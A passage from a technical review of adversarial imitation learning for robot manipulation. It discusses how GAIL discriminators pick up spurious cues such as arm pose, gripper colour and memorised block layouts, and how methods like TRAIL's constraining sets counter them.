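A smaller experiment by Merel and colleagues gives better evidence for choosing features that carry over between bodies. The expert was a two-link arm, the agent was a three-link arm, and the discriminator received only the vector from the arm's tip to the target. The three-link arm learned to reach. Merel and colleagues could choose this feature because they knew that reaching depends on the distance between the tip and the target. Choi and colleagues later attempted a similar transfer from images, where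 the encoder had to learn such a feature.

### Object positions instead of images

Zhu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a robot arm that manipulates objects. The policy received a small camera image and the arm's joint positions and velocities. The discriminator received object positions from the simulator instead of an image. The researchers masked out the arm's state because, they reported, it drew the discriminator towards irrelevant aspects of how the arm was controlled.

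The agent's reward was an equal mix of the discriminator's $-\log(1-D)$, capped at 10, and a task reward. The task reward rose in steps, for example when the arm reached a block, lifted it and stacked it. Each task had 30 demonstrations, and some training episodes started from states in the middle of a demonstration.

| Task | Object features given to the discriminator | Better reward on its own |
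|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Gripper to block | Task reward |
| Stack two blocks | Gripper to each block | Task reward |
| Clear two blocks off the table | Positions of both blocks, gripper to each | Task reward |
| Clear a toy and a box off the table | Positions of both, gripper to each | Task reward |
| Pour from a mug | Position of the mug, gripper to mug, mug to container | Imitation reward |
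| Sort toy planes and cars into boxes | Gripper to nearest plane and nearest car | Task reward |

The mixed reward gave the highest returns on all six tasks, though the task reward alone did as well on lifting. The trained agents also outperformed the person who had demonstrated the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time on the stacking task to find out which parts mattered. Some of the resulting agents learned to stack, with average returns above 400, while the others only learned to lift, with returns between 200 and 300. The agent whose discriminator was given the full state of the arm only learned to lift. The same was true of the agent trained on the task reward alone, so the imitation reward seems to have contributed little or nothing when the discriminator had access to the arm's state. This is one task in simulation, but the comparison changes only the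 discriminator's input, which makes it better evidence than the humanoid videos.

Including the expert's and the agent's actions in the discriminator's input, however, made no important difference. If the agent's shaking had been the main giveaway, one would expect including actions to hurt at least as much as including arm states, since actions show the shaking most directly. The arm's pose seems a more likely giveaway, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

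Hiding the arm can remove information the task needs, as the lifting features show. Once the gripper has closed on the block, the vector between them is the same whether the block is on the table or in the air, so the discriminator can use these features to reward grasping but not lifting. The task reward had to encourage the lift. The stacking features avoid this problem because subtracting the two vectors gives the position of one block relative to the other. Zhu and colleagues found that the exact choice of features mattered little as long as they carried enough information about the task. The designer has to check that condition for each task.

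Only the discriminator and other parts of training used the simulator's measurements, so the finished policy could run on a real arm with a camera. Without further training on the real arm, it lifted a block in 64% of 25 trials and stacked blocks in 35% of 20. Before the researchers trained it to handle delayed commands, it lifted the block in 48% of trials.

### A discriminator too small to find much

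*Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (Reed, Aytar and colleagues, 2018) kept the images but weakened the discriminator. Żołna and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline, describe its two versions. In both, a convolutional network turns each image into a list of numbers, which a tiny discriminator network takes as input. Training the discriminator doesn't change the convolutional network, so the discriminator can't learn new image features to tell expert from agent.

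In one version, the convolutional network has fixed random weights. Random filters still respond to edges, colours and positions, so their outputs contain a good deal of information about the scene, but in a scrambled form. In the other version, the discriminator uses features from the critic, the part of a reinforcement learning agent that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. To make that estimate, the critic has to represent what matters for the reward, such as where the block is.

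Reed and colleagues' smallest discriminator had 128 parameters. An agent trained with it learned to stack blocks from video demonstrations and a sparse task reward, while agents that did not imitate failed to learn the task at all.

The discriminator's size limits what it can memorise. A linear classifier with 128 weights can fit arbitrary labels on only a couple of hundred images, and the agent produces thousands of new ones. The discriminator therefore can't memorise the details peculiar to each expert recording, and has to find a direction in the features along which the expert's frames generally differ from the agent's. Early in training, whether the block is in the gripper may well be such a direction.

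A small classifier can also use a difference in lighting just as easily. Żołna and colleagues make a stronger objection, which applies to any general restriction on the discriminator. A spurious cue is often simpler than the task-relevant one, and when it is, a tighter restriction leaves the network with the spurious cue. A weak discriminator helps against shortcuts that take capacity to learn, such as memorised details, but it may rely even more on a shortcut that is the simplest feature in the image.

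Using the critic's features in the discriminator can be circular too. A critic trained partly on a true task reward has reason to represent the task, but Żołna and colleagues trained their agents on the discriminator's reward alone, with expert recordings added to the agent's stored experience. If the discriminator scores a frame by its lighting, a critic trained to predict that score should learn features that represent lighting, which the discriminator then uses. On simple block lifting, critic features and random features both did satisfactorily but clearly worse than the two methods that ended the agent's episodes early. Random features held up reasonably well when irrelevant blocks were added.

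### What choosing inputs by hand requires

Hand-picked inputs work when the designer knows which quantities matter and can measure them. A simulator gives direct access to these quantities, but a physical robot needs a tracking system for every relevant object, and some tasks, like folding cloth, have no short list of positions to track. Much of the appeal of learning from images was that nobody would have to write down what matters, and listing object features brings back part of that work. Zhu and colleagues considered the list intuitive to write, and it is easier than designing a smooth reward, but they also wrote a staged task reward.

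Dropping images doesn't remove every cue either. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator received 12 positions and velocities, plus the actions. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The agent played poorly, and Sohm and colleagues suspect that the discriminator may have distinguished it from the expert by the size of the actions alone.

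Their own measurements make this doubtful. A discriminator that relied on action size would have been right almost every time, but theirs was right only 55–60% of the time, perhaps because they stopped training it whenever its accuracy on agent data passed 75%. It had learned something about the game, since its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. But the log-ratio changed by only 0.09 over the whole range, compared with 2.77 for holding the block in the worked example. Withholding the actions from the discriminator, as Merel and colleagues did, would have shown whether action size was to blame.

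### What has replaced these methods

Researchers still usually choose the discriminator's inputs by hand for walking robots. Most now use an adversarial motion prior, in which a discriminator trained on reference movements supplies a reward for style and a separate reward covers the task. *DAMP* (2026) defines a separate set of measurements for the discriminator in humanoid walking. The motion-prior baseline in *ADP* (2026) receives joint poses, joint velocities and the positions of the hands and feet. Joint angles failed as discriminator inputs for Merel and colleagues, but the reference movements in *ADP* were prepared for the robot's own body, which probably makes them easier to match.

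Das, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators*, repeated the arm experiment with a four-legged robot that uses an arm on its back to push a shopping cart. The reference movements came from a policy trained only to walk, so its arm poses did not show how to hold a cart. One discriminator received the motion of the whole body, and another received only the motion of the trunk and legs. In the simulator used for training, the policies trained with these discriminators both survived at least 97% of episodes.

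| Training | Survival in a second simulator |
|---|---|
| Discriminator receives trunk and legs | 94.4% |
| Fixed walking policy, only the arm learns | 66.0% |
| No discriminator | 63.6% |
| Discriminator receives the whole body | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the whole-body discriminator tended to keep its arm close to its trunk, as the reference did, and lost its grip on the cart. As the second term of the equation predicts for a cue the agent controls, the agent copied the arm pose at the expense of the task. The damage hardly showed until the robot moved to the second simulator, so good training results are not enough to rule out such a cue.

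Some recent manipulation methods drop the discriminator but still focus on objects. *HandMimicX* (2026) extracts hand and object movements from first-person videos, then trains a robot hand with a manually designed reward for approaching the object, touching it in the right places, matching the demonstrated gesture and moving the object to its target poses. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly rewards the robot for following the recorded paths of the object and the hand. Removing the discriminator removes the risk of discriminator shortcuts, but a person again has to choose the reward terms, and the researchers report tuning their weights carefully.

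Later papers also hide the arm in the policy's camera images, mainly so that policies can transfer between bodies. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot in each image with a plain silhouette and found that success hardly changed, for example 97% against 99% on simulated stacking and 70% against 76% on a real robot. *Phantom* (2025) blacks out the human hand in videos and draws a robot in its place. *Cloak* (2026) masks the gripper in the wrist camera's image and randomly distorts the mask's outline during training, because the outline could otherwise reveal which robot it covers. The outline would also matter for a discriminator, because a silhouette hides the arm's colour and texture but still shows its pose, the cue that Zhu and colleagues wanted to remove.

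Measuring object positions may become less necessary. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained image network that groups image features into a few "slots", roughly one per object. A policy that received these slots picked up a cube in 55.0% of trials, compared with 32.6% for a policy that received a single summary of the whole image. Using sixteen times as many image features without the grouping gave no improvement. The experiments tested policies rather than discriminators, and a discriminator would still need some way to tell which slot contains the arm.

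Żołna and colleagues instead left the discriminator's images intact, including the arm and the background, and added a training constraint to make the discriminator ignore what doesn't matter. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang did the reverse of hiding the arm and gave the discriminator only eight joint positions.

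## A discriminator that memorised where the blocks were

Żołna and colleagues found that two blocks irrelevant to the task could make GAIL fail, even when the expert and the agent shared the same robot, camera and lighting. They first released this work in 2019 and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020. Their diagnostic experiments are the most direct evidence of what a discriminator learns when it goes wrong.

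### The lifting tasks

The experiments used simulated versions of two commercial robot arms.

| | Jaco | Sawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 20 × 20 cm | 35 × 35 cm |
| Cameras (64 × 64 pixels) | One in front | Front left and front right |
| What the policy controls | Speeds of nine joints | Velocity and rotation of the hand, plus the gripper |
| Decisions per second | 20 | 10 |

For each task, a person recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D motion controller. In each 200-step test episode, the simulator adds 1 to the score for every step in which the arm has achieved the goal, so the maximum is 200. An agent that takes 40 steps to lift a block and then holds it up scores 160. The imitating agents never received this score during training.

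The agents learned with D4PG, an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning it can learn from steps taken by another policy. It trains on random batches from a replay memory, which here held up to a million past steps. Żołna and colleagues also put the demonstrations in the memory and added some expert steps to every batch. The discriminator had its own image network and received camera frames without actions. It also trained with data augmentation, including random brightness changes, cropping and rotation, so the baseline was already stronger than standard GAIL.

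In the "lift" task, the Sawyer arm has to pick up a red cube that is alone on the table. The "lift distracted" task adds a blue and a green block, which the arm can ignore. Every method did satisfactorily on the plain version, including GAIL and behaviour cloning. With the extra blocks, behaviour cloning scored about the same as before and GAIL failed. An agent whose only aid was actor early stopping, which ends episodes early so that successes stay rare in agent data, fell from a best score of about 165 to about 30. The corrected method, which trains the discriminator to ignore the opening frames of each episode, reached about 155 without the extra blocks and 180 with them.

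The behaviour cloning result makes it unlikely that the extra blocks made the images too hard to interpret, because the behaviour cloning network had to find the red cube in the same pictures. Behaviour cloning has no discriminator, and the blue block's position doesn't help predict how the person moved the arm.

Behaviour cloning can also memorise layouts if the demonstrations hardly vary. LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot policies that follow written instructions, has 50 demonstrations per task in nearly the same layout. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-PRO* that policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO nearly collapsed when objects moved. One kept reaching for the usual place after the researchers removed the bottle it was meant to pick up. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations rearranged into random layouts and gave it explicit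 object positions. When objects swapped positions, it succeeded in 51% to 94% of trials in three of the four task suites, where no earlier model exceeded 20%.

### Why two more blocks are enough

Unlike the lamp and the background in the earlier examples, the extra blocks do not differ systematically between expert and agent. If both sets of layouts come from the same random process, a discriminator with unlimited demonstrations could not use the blocks to tell expert from agent. It can do so here only because there are 100 recordings, and a network can memorise the arrangement of blocks in each.

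A rough calculation shows why one block is hard to exploit in this way and three are easy. Suppose the blocks can start anywhere in the 35 × 35 cm workspace and the discriminator can locate a block to within a 2 cm square, which is three or four pixels wide if the workspace fills the image. One block then has about 306 distinguishable positions.

| Blocks on the table | Distinguishable layouts | Chance that a new layout matches one of 100 demonstrations |
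|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 28% |
| 2 | 94,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 29 million | 0.0003% |

The replay memory holds a million steps, or 5,000 full-length episodes. With one block, about 16 of those episodes would start with the block in any given square, so some agent frames would look like the opening of each demonstration, and the discriminator could not label them all correctly by position. With three blocks, there is less than a 2% chance that even one of the 5,000 episodes would match any demonstration, so the discriminator can treat each of the 100 demonstration layouts as a sign of the expert.

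The extra blue and green blocks also usually stay in place for the whole episode, while the red cube moves when the arm lifts it, so the positions of the extra blocks can identify a demonstration in every frame. The agent cannot choose its starting layout. To earn a high score, it would have to push the blocks into one of the memorised arrangements, which would teach it nothing about lifting.

The augmentation that Żołna and colleagues used does little about this. Cropping and rotation move all the blocks together, so the distances between them stay in the same proportion, and brightness changes don't change their positions. Collecting more demonstrations would be impractical, since covering the three-block layouts as densely as 100 demonstrations cover the one-block layouts would take more than nine million.

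### Starting the agent from the expert's layouts

To test whether layouts were the problem, Żołna and colleagues ran a version called "lift distracted seeded", in which each of the agent's training episodes started from a layout drawn at random from the demonstrations. Expert and agent episodes now started from the same layouts, so the discriminator could not use the first few frames to distinguish them. Test episodes still started from fresh layouts, which kept the scores comparable with those of the ordinary version.

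From this experiment, they concluded that memorisation was "one major culprit" behind GAIL's decline. The experiment supports a causal interpretation better than the comparison of tasks does, because it changed only the overlap between the two sets of starting layouts and kept the number of blocks, the images and the learning algorithm the same.

Seeding has limited use beyond diagnosis. A simulator can restore a recorded layout exactly, but on a real table someone would have to put three blocks back to within about a centimetre before every episode. Seeding also limits the agent's training to 100 layouts, while the tests use others. The corrected method was the only one that worked when starting positions varied freely during training, and it scored higher than the human demonstrator on lift distracted.

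### Scoring demonstrations that the discriminator had never received

Żołna and colleagues then recorded 25 more demonstrations of lift distracted and kept them out of training. The discriminator trained with early stopping alone gave the original demonstrations almost the maximum score on average and the new ones only about 0.25. The same kind of person did the same task in both sets, so the quality of the behaviour doesn't explain the difference. The corrected discriminator gave the two sets almost identical averages.

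A score of 0.25 means that the discriminator rates the frame as three times as likely to come from the agent as from the expert. A perfect imitator would have scored about the same, because its layouts would also be new. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, a frame scored at 0.25 gets 0.29, while one scored at 0.99 gets 4.6. The agent could therefore lift the cube exactly as the person did and get about a sixteenth of the reward.

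Żołna and colleagues also took two measurements inside the discriminator. They attached two small classifiers to its last image layer and blocked the classifiers' gradients so that they could not alter what the discriminator learned.

- One classifier had to separate expert from agent using only the first frames of episodes, before any lifting had begun.
- For the other, the researchers split the demonstrations at random into two halves, and the classifier had to predict which half a demonstration belonged to. Behaviour can't help with this, because the halves differ only by chance. Success requires features that identify individual recordings.

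Both classifiers were more accurate on the uncorrected discriminator's features than on the corrected one's. Accuracy stayed above chance (50%) with both discriminators, and Żołna and colleagues explain that this is true of any useful discriminator, because it has to represent the red cube's position to judge the task, and that position already helps to tell one demonstration from another.

Image generators have the same problem when data are scarce. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained generators on subsets of a set of 70,000 face photographs. Each run began well, but then the pictures got worse, and this happened sooner with fewer photographs. Meanwhile, the discriminator increasingly scored held-out photographs like generated pictures. Karras and colleagues took the gap between the average scores of training photographs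 and generated pictures, and measured what fraction of that gap the average score of held-out photographs had moved. The fraction is 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when held-out photographs score like generated ones. If the robot's own frames had an average score near 0, the fraction for the block-lifting discriminator would be about 0.75. This comparison is rough, because Karras and colleagues use the network's raw outputs rather than probabilities. Augmentation largely solved the problem for the image generators, though it did harm with 140,000 images, counting mirrored copies. The robot's discriminator needed augmentation but still failed with it, because the augmentations do not change how the blocks lie relative to one another.

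A held-out test detects memorisation but misses a systematic cue. If a lamp had been on in all 125 demonstrations and off whenever the agent practised, the new demonstrations would also have scored near 1. In a simulator, one could check for both by moving only the blue block and rescoring the frame, just as Sohm and colleagues varied the distance between peg and ball while holding everything else fixed.

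### What a reward of 1 or 0 can still teach

The remaining diagnostic experiment used the fixed reward described in the first section, which is 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. Agents trained with it scored about half as much as the corrected method on plain lifting, but almost zero with the extra blocks.

These agents learned to lift even though they earned no reward for their own steps. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had used the same rewards as an imitation method in its own right. It fills the replay memory with demonstrations that carry a reward of 1 per step, gives the agent's own steps a reward of 0, and draws half of each batch from each source.

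The critic, which estimates future reward, learns from these batches. For action $a$ in situation $s$, its estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $r$ is the reward, $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the expert and the agent both sometimes take this action in this situation, with frequencies $p_E$ and $p_A$. The critic then receives conflicting rewards, and minimising the squared error makes it settle on their average:

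$$\frac{p_E\cdot 1+p_A\cdot 0}{p_E+p_A}=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}.$$

This is the ideal discriminator's output from the first section, applied to state-action pairs. The fixed labels do not evaluate behaviour, but the critic does so by averaging them where the two datasets overlap. When the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the average is one half, which matches the minimum effective reward that Reddy and colleagues give for their default settings.

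The discounted term extends the reward to situations outside the demonstrations. If the agent can get from a new situation to a demonstrated one, some of the demonstrated situation's value passes back to the earlier step. With the discount of 0.99 that Żołna and colleagues used, about 60% of that value remains after passing back 50 steps. This gives the agent a reason to return to demonstrated situations when it strays. Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander that started from positions absent from the demonstrations. SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time. The rate fell to 41% when the discount was set to zero, which stops value from passing back, and to 12% without the agent's own experience.

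They also show that SQIL's training gradient matches that of a form of behaviour cloning, except for one term involving the value of the starting state. The cloning part raises the value of the expert's actions, and a penalty keeps the values consistent with the transitions between states. The half-score on plain lifting may therefore come more from the demonstrations in the replay memory than from any learned reward. If so, a GAIL agent that scores about half of what a better method achieves could have a discriminator that contributes nothing.

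SQIL can outperform a method that trains a discriminator on images. In a car-racing game, its agent scored 704 on average, the same as the expert, while a GAIL agent with the same learning algorithm scored −66, about as badly as random driving. When the car started at right angles to the road, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, SQIL scored 375, GAIL −97 and behaviour cloning −45.

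Averaging fails when the critic can tell the two sets of data apart, which probably explains the collapse with extra blocks. The critic also receives images, so it can assign high values to the 100 demonstrated layouts and low values to all others. Almost no agent frame then resembles an expert frame closely enough for their rewards to mix or value to pass between them. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) argues, in a related objection to SQIL, that when an episode starts far from the demonstrations, nearly every reward around it is zero, and learning has to wait until the agent happens to reach a demonstrated situation. With three blocks, nearly every episode starts far from the demonstrations in this sense, even if the red cube is in a familiar place.

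This account doesn't explain why SQIL failed when behaviour cloning, which is closely related to it, learned to lift with the extra blocks. The relation holds for soft Q-learning, which turns the critic's values directly into action probabilities. But in D4PG, a separate policy follows the critic's estimate of which action is better. The critic has data only on the expert's actions in the memorised layouts, so it may never learn that other actions are worse there.

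### Why general regularisation does not solve it

The usual remedy for memorisation is regularisation, which restricts a network so that it cannot fit every detail of its training data. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. It did slightly better than GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks, and they left it out of the main comparisons.

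They argue that this sort of restriction uses no information about the task. The discriminator needs the red cube's position to detect whether the arm has lifted it. The blue block is the same sort of object in the same images, and moving it changes about as many pixels. Depending on how tight it is, the restriction will therefore probably either hide both objects' positions or preserve both.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) support the general point with a theorem in *ZIN*. They prove that if data from several sources are pooled without a record of each example's source, inputs and labels alone can't determine which features have a stable relation to the label and which are spurious. They illustrate this with two datasets of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In both, shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%. In the first dataset, the label depends on shape, and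 colour agrees with the label in 80% of one half of the images and 90% of the other. In the second, the label depends on colour, and shape agrees with the label in 80% of one half and 70% of the other. Once the halves are pooled, the two datasets have identical statistics, so no method can tell from the pooled data which feature to trust.

Lin and colleagues then tested the trained networks on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

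| Method | Accuracy when the label depends on shape | Accuracy when it depends on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the groups itself | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with the true groups supplied | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that a certain kind of feature is spurious, so it did well where that assumption was right and very badly where it was wrong. Only the method with extra information did well in both cases.

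The setting differs from GAIL, where a frame's features depend on its source, but the discriminator faces the same ambiguity. Suppose the person had been asked to lift the red cube while keeping the other two blocks in particular arrangements. The layout would then be relevant to the task, but the recordings and their "expert" and "agent" labels could be identical. A method that uses only the frames and their labels must therefore treat the two tasks alike and get at least one of them wrong.

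The argument applies less to memorisation than to systematic cues, because learning 100 unrelated layouts takes more capacity than learning that expert frames often show a red cube off the table. The fixed random features described in the previous section support this. They held up reasonably well with the extra blocks, so the paper's remark that lift distracted made all the baselines fail is too sweeping. When Żołna and colleagues combined random features with actor early stopping, the agent beat behaviour cloning on that task, which only the corrected method also did. But the agent still overfitted and scored clearly lower than the corrected method, which uses a set of frames, chosen by the designer, in which nobody has yet started the task. General regularisation lacks that information.

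## Constraining sets, which teach the discriminator to ignore frames without the task

A designer can often identify frames in which nobody has started the task, which the expert and agent labels don't indicate. Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), by Żołna and colleagues, adds this information to GAIL. The designer chooses two constraining sets, $\mathcal{I}_E$ from the expert's recordings and $\mathcal{I}_A$ from the agent's, so that only spurious features distinguish one set from the other. A discriminator that separates them must be using something irrelevant to the task, and training then pushes it to stop. The designer doesn't have to know what the cue is, because the same two sets work against a lamp, a scratched gripper and memorised block positions.

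### The objective

For a batch of $N$ expert frames $s_E$ and $N$ agent frames $s_A$, the ordinary GAIL objective is

$$G(s_E,s_A)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log D(s_E^{(i)})+\log\bigl(1-D(s_A^{(i)})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

TRAIL also draws a batch $\hat s_E$ from $\mathcal{I}_E$ and a batch $\hat s_A$ from $\mathcal{I}_A$, and measures the discriminator's balanced accuracy on them:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,\Pr\bigl[D(\hat s_E)\ge\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\,\Pr\bigl[D(\hat s_A)<\tfrac12\bigr].$$

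This is the share of expert frames that it labels "expert", averaged with the share of agent frames that it labels "agent". Guessing gives one half. The discriminator then maximises

$$L=G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{accuracy}\ge\tfrac12\bigr]\,G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

The first term increases when the discriminator tells expert from agent on ordinary frames, as in GAIL. The second subtracts the same quantity for the constraining frames, so classifying them worse raises the discriminator's objective. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only while the discriminator does at least as well as chance on the constraining sets. The agent's reward is still $-\log(1-D)$.

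### One batch with numbers

Suppose the task is to lift a cube, and the gripper is dark in the expert's recordings but light in the agent's. A batch might have four frames from anywhere in the expert's episodes, four from anywhere in the agent's, and eight opening frames, four from the expert and four from the agent.

| Frames | Discriminator's scores | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, whole episode | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 4 of 4 |
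| Agent, whole episode | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4 of 4 |
| Expert, opening | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 3 of 4 |
| Agent, opening | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 of 4 |

The whole-episode frames give $G=-2.14$ and the opening frames give $-4.01$. Accuracy on the opening frames is 75%, so the penalty applies and $L=-2.14+4.01=1.87$.

Lifting has not begun in the opening frames, so the discriminator probably used the gripper's colour to classify six of them correctly. If it stopped using the colour and gave all eight opening frames a score of 0.5, their $G$ would fall to −5.55. Without the colour, the whole-episode frames might also be harder to classify, which would lower their $G$ to, say, −2.60. Even so, $L$ would rise from 1.87 to 2.95, so training moves the network away from using the colour.

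The condition on accuracy keeps the penalty from rewarding a discriminator that reverses the labels. Without it, the discriminator could score the expert's opening frames at 0.01 and the agent's at 0.99, which would lower their $G$ to −36.8 and raise $L$ to about 34.7, even though the discriminator would still depend on the colour. With the condition, this discriminator's accuracy on the opening frames is zero, so the penalty disappears and only the ordinary GAIL term trains the network.

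The penalty is weakest on the frames that the discriminator scores highest. For an expert's opening frame with score $D$, it pushes down with a strength of $1-D$ on the network's raw output, which is the number that the network converts into a probability. The strength is 0.6 for the frame scored 0.4, 0.2 for the frame scored 0.8, and 0.01 for a frame scored 0.99. A discriminator that already gives scores near 1 because of a cue would therefore be slow to unlearn it, which is a good reason to apply the penalty from the start of training.

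The penalty isn't applied to the later frames, where the agent should earn most of its reward. It can still help there because one network scores every frame, and weights that respond to a dark gripper in frame 5 will usually respond to it in frame 150 too. A large enough network could in principle ignore the colour while the arm is near its starting position and use it afterwards. The nearly equal scores for new and old demonstrations are evidence that the network didn't do this with memorised layouts.

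### Opening frames or random behaviour

Żołna and colleagues tried two ways to build the sets. The simpler one takes the first ten frames of every expert and agent episode, which is half a second for the Jaco arm and one second for the Sawyer. This needs no new data, and it works even if the designer can no longer access the place where the expert recorded the demonstrations. The other method records a policy acting at random in both the expert's and the agent's settings. This requires extra recording, but the sets show the arm in many more positions.

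They compared the two on the hardest version of the lifting task, which had a gripper of a different colour and two irrelevant blocks, and found no clear difference. They used opening frames everywhere else, with the same number for every task.

On two Jaco tasks, putting a cube in a box and stacking a banana, using the first 1 to 20 frames of each episode worked well, and performance gradually declined beyond 20. One frame per episode can be enough because the first image shows both the gripper's colour and the layout of the blocks. Longer sets probably do worse because they include some real progress on the task, which the penalty teaches the discriminator to ignore. After a second, the person has started to reach for the object and an untrained agent has not.

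DisentanGAIL provides better evidence for using recordings of random behaviour. When Cetin and Celiktutan removed only the method's near-zero limit on these recordings, scores fell on all four of their harder tasks, in which the agent and the expert differed in both appearance and build.

| Task | With random recordings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Striker | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Hopper | 0.75 | 0.62 |
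| Half-cheetah | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The two arm tasks lost the most. The newer methods of Choi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also train on random behaviour from both settings, so this way of teaching a network what to ignore has remained in use after TRAIL.

### Results on manipulation tasks

The main comparison covered four tasks: lifting a cube and stacking with the Sawyer arm, and stacking a banana and inserting a block with the Jaco arm. Żołna and colleagues did not deliberately add spurious features to these tasks.

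| Method | What it learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Demonstration images | Expert level on all four |
| GAIL with actor early stopping | Demonstration images | Behind TRAIL, no success on insertion |
| GAIL | Demonstration images | Failure |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations with actions | Partial success on lifting only |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | Demonstrations and the true success reward | Success on lifting only |

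GAIL with actor early stopping is TRAIL without the constraining sets, so the gap between them is the fairest measure of what the sets add. The gap was widest on insertion, where the table also holds distracting objects that a discriminator could memorise.

The last row of the table shows that a good discriminator can do more than remove the need to write a reward. The true reward gave the agent no guidance until it first succeeded, but a discriminator's score can rise as the arm approaches the object, which makes harder tasks learnable. How well GAIL performs is less clear than the table suggests, because Żołna and colleagues elsewhere call its performance on plain lifting satisfactory.

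#### A gripper of a different colour

Żołna and colleagues made the expert differ systematically from the agent by changing the expert's gripper from light to dark, and left the lifting task otherwise the same. They meant the change to represent wear and scratches, which can alter a real robot's appearance after the demonstrations are recorded. The agent cannot repaint its gripper, so the colour is an uncontrollable cue, like the background in the first section's worked example.

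GAIL with early stopping after 100 steps got worse, even though its training images had random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. Those changes affect the whole picture, so a dark gripper still looks dark next to the table and the arm. TRAIL solved the task and scored higher than the person who gave the demonstrations. This is possible because the score counts the steps with the cube in the air. If the discriminator gives such frames the highest reward, the agent gains by lifting the cube sooner than the person did.

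They then combined the new colour with the two irrelevant blocks. TRAIL learned more slowly, but it eventually outperformed behaviour cloning with either version of the constraining sets. GAIL made no progress. The new colour did not affect behaviour cloning, as one would expect if the colour never varied within the demonstrations and so could not help predict the person's actions.

These two experiments test different kinds of cue. The discriminator could tell expert from agent by the gripper's colour however many demonstrations there were, but it can do so by the block positions only because there are few demonstrations. A single penalty on the opening frames dealt with both cues.

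### Augmentation and constraining sets together

All these discriminators were trained with data augmentation, which changed colours, cropped and rotated images, added random noise, and sometimes hid one of the cameras, always leaving at least one visible. Żołna and colleagues repeated two tasks without augmentation and reported the best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs. The scores are approximate, out of a maximum of 200.

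| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with distractors | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with distractors | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

On plain lifting, augmentation raised GAIL's score by 50 points and made little difference to TRAIL. With augmentation, GAIL with early stopping scored slightly higher than TRAIL, 165 to 155, which conflicts with the paper's statement that this version of GAIL always did worse. The scores are approximate, so a difference of 10 means little, and with a single cube on the table the constraining sets had little to correct.

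With distractors, augmentation alone added 25 points and the constraining sets alone added 5, but together they added 175. Augmentation was therefore necessary on this task but far from sufficient.

Żołna and colleagues showed that constraining sets and augmentation have to work together when the scene is cluttered. One plausible explanation, which they didn't test, is that each blocks a shortcut the other leaves open. The constraining sets stop the discriminator from using features of the opening frames, such as the block layout. They don't directly stop it from memorising a later frame, for example one where the arm is halfway to the cube in a pose that occurs only once in the recordings. Augmentation makes individual frames harder to memorise but preserves the layout.

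### Why features that hide the setting were not enough

Żołna and colleagues also tried Stadie and colleagues' method, which uses gradient reversal to train features that don't reveal where a frame came from. They report that in their tasks, where expert and agent shared a single setting, it "did not adequately prevent the formation of spurious associations". They give no numbers, so this is weaker evidence than the other comparisons, but the method's math suggests why it would struggle.

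Without failed demonstrations, the domain label and the expert label are identical, so hiding one also hides the other. Recording failures in the expert's setting solves this for a camera angle, because successes and failures there share the same angle.

Unlike camera angles, the 100 memorised layouts of the successful demonstrations still identify the expert perfectly, because each failed demonstration starts from its own layout. The rough model from the section on camera angles allows a comparison, again assuming that a third of the frames come from each source and that the block is held in 80% of expert frames and 20% of the others.

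| Cue | Bits about expert label | Bits about domain label | Cue disappears when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block held | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| Camera angle | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Layout matches a successful demonstration | 0.92 | 0.25 | 3.65 |

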